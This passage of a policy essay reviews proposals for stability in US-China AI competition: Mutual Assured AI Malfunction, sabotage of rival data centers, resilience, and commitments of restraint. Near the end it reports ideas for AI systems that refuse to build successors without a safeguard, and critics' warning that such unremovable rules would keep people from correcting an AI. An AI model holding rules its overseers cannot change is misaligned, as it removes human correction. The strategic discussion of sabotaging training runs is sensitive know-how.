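Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each side should hold back because it expects any bid for dominance to fail. A leader could bury its data centers, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened. They want states to agree not to bury data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They would also put data centers far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks computers that only run consumer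 services. The standoff would give governments time to find a safer way to develop superintelligence together.

MAIM keeps sabotage likely to succeed and easy to carry out, so under the attack rule the state that is behind has more reason to attempt it. MAIM produces peace only if the leader recognizes this and gives up its bid for dominance, so that the other state no longer expects to be dominated.

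### Sabotage before dominance, punishment after attack

A state with secure nuclear forces can wait when a radar signal is ambiguous, because it can still retaliate after an attack. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, so an ambiguous report about the rival's laboratory becomes a reason to act.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to launch one. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that MAIM relies on acting first rather than retaliating, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because Iran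 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with and the United States bombed it because threats hadn't worked.

Nuclear deterrence and the threat of sabotage also differ in how much a state loses if its gamble fails. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller objected that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a state gains 100 from a successful bid for dominance and loses 10 by making the attempt. If sabotage only ends the project, the bid is worthwhile unless the rival has at least a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If the bid instead risked nuclear retaliation and a loss of 1,000, a chance of just over 8 percent would be enough to deter it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a nuclear threat can deter even when it is doubtful, while a threat of sabotage has to be nearly certain.

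Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if the leader keeps racing. The leader would have to spend money on protection, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is a fair defense of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is much more modest than the claim that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney check MAIM for seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence effective. They find four missing: a clear red line, a visible attack, an identifiable attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether a state could still retaliate after an attack, whether sabotage would succeed, and whether people can keep control of the technology.

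Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't need an identifiable attacker, because sabotage stops a project whoever is responsible. That is true, but a threat deters people only if they connect it with their own behavior. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues say gives saboteurs useful cover. A company that blames a failed run on a software bug will fix the bug and try again. The best-hidden sabotage may therefore delay a project without deterring anyone.

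### Whether the threat would work

Mazarr doubts that a threat to destroy a rival's AI program is credible, because neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that even hacking carries a nuclear risk. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer a chance of American domination to such a strike.

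Hendrycks and Khoja think a saboteur has much easier targets. The most advanced AI systems need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to bury. Most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of new chips for months or years. This seems right as long as companies train their best models in a few enormous buildings. But a government that believed the threat would have a strong reason to spread the work over many sites, which would weaken the threat. Mazarr also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to stop the attack.

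A state also has to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a leader could advance in small steps, each too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a clear enough line, and they argue that vague lines can also deter. American generals, for example, have indicated that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating the attack would have to be.

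However, a country would find it much harder to avoid AI research than to avoid taking down the American power grid, because its AI companies do that research every day. The final step to full automation might look like one more improvement.

In *Refining MAIM*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis recalls an earlier proposal for an international moratorium that its members would enforce with airstrikes if necessary. Such a plan assumes that governments can detect dangerous progress early enough to prevent superintelligence. Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most forecasts it takes months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold if one is needed. An earlier threshold would give governments more time, but ordinary research would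 cross it more often.

Either threshold depends on knowing what a rival's laboratories are doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan would improve it through inspections. They are partly right, but MAIM also gives a mistaken report more serious consequences, because governments will have agreed in advance that such a report justifies sabotage. In 1964 American analysts were watching the wrong Chinese plant, but the mistake caused no deaths because no government had a policy of acting on such intelligence.

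Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would reveal many secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to be recognizable, for example by running on distinct hardware. This might reassure a rival about drones or targeting software, but it would help less with a general research system, which could switch from designing medicines to designing weapons without changing its hardware.

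Finally, sabotage could lead to war. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other obsessively and was always ready to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think gradual escalation would reduce the danger, because a rival would learn from the mild early steps that it had gone too far. Similar signals failed in Proud Prophet because neither side believed the other. But the first steps in MAIM are far from lethal, and states have hacked one another for decades without a war. The risk would rise if companies fixed their security and missile strikes became the only sabotage that still worked.

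Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives rough odds for the whole argument:

- a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence
- a 60 percent chance that, expecting this, China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months
- a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

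Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. They are one researcher's guesses, and if each were ten points higher or lower, the result would be 39 or 15 percent. Even 39 percent makes it hard to accept Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers. The estimate also covers only a delay. Delaney treats whether the standoff could last for years as a separate question, and thinks that depends on whether each side can verify that the other isn't secretly racing.

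One advantage of MAIM over competing proposals is that nobody has to trust a promise from a state that already dominates, because no state gets that far. The leader only has to keep its projects vulnerable to sabotage, and its rival can check this while the rival still has the power to respond.

The state that is behind also has to promise to stop its sabotage once the leader slows down. The leader can't easily check that it has stopped, since a covert saboteur can deny it and would benefit from continuing. Delaney thinks China would probably also have to restrain its own program, since the United States would be likely to escalate if China damaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

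### Surviving an attack or a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be able to absorb an attack and still respond, which nuclear strategists call "riding out" the attack. Their strategy would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter any new weapons a rival's AI produces. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Its goals are to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and to keep the government's options open afterwards.

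The strategy reduces the incentive to attack in two ways. A more resilient AI industry lowers the chance that an attack on it would work. The ability to counter new weapons lowers the chance that a rival's lead would turn into domination, so the United States would have less reason to attack first if it ever fell behind. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes the related argument that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive AI strategy. A country that expects to remain competitive after losing in one area has less reason to treat that loss as a threat to its survival.

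Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues divides the options for preventing attacks into three groups: protecting and preempting, threatening and responding, and reassuring and rewarding.

Protection includes missile defenses, camouflage, stronger buildings and software, and spare capacity. It doesn't depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise, but most of the cost comes at the start, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller warns that a low chance of success won't discourage an attack that costs almost nothing.

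Under the attack rule, defenses good enough to deter bombing may do nothing to deter a cyberattack. Suppose a state is 90 percent sure it will be dominated, which it counts as a loss of 100, and bombing adds an expected loss of 32. Protection has to reduce bombing's chance of success from 80 percent to below about 36 percent to make it a bad gamble. If a deniable cyberattack adds an expected loss of only 3, its chance of success has to fall below about 3 percent.

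Preempting also makes an attack less likely to succeed, but at the risk of starting the war that the defender wanted to avoid.

Threats of retaliation make attacking less attractive. Threatening the attacker's own AI industry may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly give up its program to destroy a better one. Mueller and his colleagues compare this to trading a rook for a queen. The defender therefore has to threaten something more valuable, but that threat becomes less believable as the attack gets smaller. China would have to take seriously the chance of nuclear retaliation for a large missile attack on American data centers, but not for a few unexplained training failures. A government that can't identify the saboteur also can't threaten anyone in particular, so Mueller favors better ways of tracing attacks, which are useful under almost any strategy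 and don't threaten other states.

Protecting AI projects conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see an effort to harden AI projects as a drastic escalation. Mueller accepts that a country can't make its AI industry as safe as possible and also leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival.

The Cold War parallel helps only partly. A missile submarine that can survive an attack allows its owner to wait and poses little extra danger to a rival that doesn't attack, but a frontier AI project that can survive an attack may be exactly what the rival fears. Protecting power grids, hospitals and nuclear command systems is therefore safer than heavily protecting the most advanced training runs. The United States would even benefit if China's nuclear forces became more secure, for the same reason that Schelling's businessman might buy his partner a padlock. A China that could still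 retaliate would have less to fear from an American lead in AI.

Building defenses largely avoids the commitment problem, since a country that can survive its rival's lead doesn't have to trust the rival. But the country has to build those defenses in advance. Each side could keep up with the other's new weapons if AI improved slowly, but if AI sped up its own development and made years of progress in a few months, a country might have prepared for the wrong attack.

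### Making defeat tolerable

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. They call such a threat "trampling". By restraint, they mean lowering the chance that a decisive lead would result in domination, without changing the rival's missiles or the American data centers. They respond to the objection that this would only help America's enemies by arguing that the United States would benefit too, because a war with a country nearly as powerful would be extremely damaging even if it won.

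Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. First, a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a government with a decisive advantage and a rapidly growing economy. Second, a president who has no wish to dominate China may lose an election, or may feel differently once domination becomes easy.

Patell and Guest then go through the ways in which states usually show that they are sincere:

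- **Paying a cost now.** An aggressive government would pay as readily as a peaceful one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it can dominate. Promising to pay regardless in the future has the same weakness.
- **Staking its reputation.** American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries would have little power to punish a dominant state.
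- **Leaving a deposit.** The United States could put assets in escrow and get them back only if it kept its word. The deposit would have to be worth more than domination.

The deposit is the most promising of these proposals because the United States would lose something definite if it broke its promise. But a state with a decisive advantage might be able to take the deposit back by force. Whoever held it would need some protection that AI couldn't defeat, and if such protection existed, the lead would not be completely decisive.

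A stronger solution would make domination impossible for the leader. The United States could build AI systems that can't design weapons capable of overwhelming a rival, or that refuse to do so. Patell and Guest find serious difficulties with this. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. An adversary would have to verify that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Ordinary scientific research might produce the dangerous weapons anyway. An obedient system could also help build a successor without the same limits.

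In principle, each generation of AI could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the safeguard. Delaney suggests adding a rule against overthrowing foreign governments to the document that sets out how an American model should behave, along with an instruction to block any new AI without that rule. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI could help countries make binding commitments. But Patell and Guest warn that a rule nobody can remove would be dangerous if its designers had made a mistake, since people might need to change an AI's goals to prevent an accident. A government might also lock in a much worse rule.

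None of this would fully reassure China if a decisive American lead were certain, but Patell and Guest are more hopeful because it is not. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 70 percent chance that a decisive lead is possible, an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it, and an 80 percent chance that it would then use it to dominate China. Domination is then about 45 percent likely. If domination is a loss of 100 and an attack has an 80 percent chance of preventing it, attacking avoids an expected loss of almost 36, which is more than the loss of 32 it adds. If diplomacy lowered the chance that the United States would use its lead to dominate China to 70 percent, the avoided loss would fall to about 31 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. If Chinese leaders were certain that the United States would get a decisive lead, diplomacy would have to lower that chance to below 40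 percent.

A weak promise can therefore prevent a war when the fear behind the war is also uncertain. The promise may not need to be permanent if China expects to catch up. Patell and Guest recommend combining several near-term measures, including regular diplomacy and rules that require American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty.

A leader might also keep its promise because it would lose too much by breaking it. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that ensures victory from one that lets a country win while losing almost nothing. Even a country sure to win might not want to spend time and money subduing China when it could be getting rich, and it would risk losing cities if a few Chinese warheads survived. If the risk to its cities is what restrains the leader, however, the remaining warheads protect China more than the promise does.

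### Mutual restraint and shared gains

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programs and would cooperate against dangers they share, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Each would also gather better intelligence, invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents. If this worked, it would lower both the expected chance of domination and the harm a rival's lead could do.

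Mazarr agrees that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His strategy depends more on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither country ever faces a single moment when it must attack or submit. This forecast is more likely to hold for weapons than for hacking. If it is wrong, a government that expects to be permanently dominated by next month will have little reason to keep its promise not to attack, just when that promise matters most.

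Parts of the plan also conflict. Mazarr wants more openness about AI programs, but his protective measures include hiding and dispersing them. Each government would want to see its rival's program while hiding its own. The two governments might agree on which facilities to declare and which to protect, but a pledge of restraint doesn't settle that.

Sharing the benefits of AI would directly reduce the loss from coming second. In Tan's model, the advantage of deploying first disappears as the follower's share approaches half. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that cooperation can influence whether rivals race. It illustrates the usual case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

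A country that races alone might have to give its rival 1.5 of its 4. Racing alone would then be worth only 2.5, so each country would do best to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. But if one raced anyway, the other would get 2 by racing too and only 1.5 by waiting. Sharing therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, and the winner must still hand over the 1.5.

A winner may give away almost nothing once it is stronger, as the Nanjing experiment showed. Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behavior. He mentions technology exchanges and joint development by American and Chinese companies, which could begin before either country had a decisive lead. China would then already have part of the benefit, instead of relying on a promise that the United States would be generous later. But shared technology would also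 help China compete and perhaps attack, so an American government that still hoped for a decisive lead would be reluctant to share its most important models.
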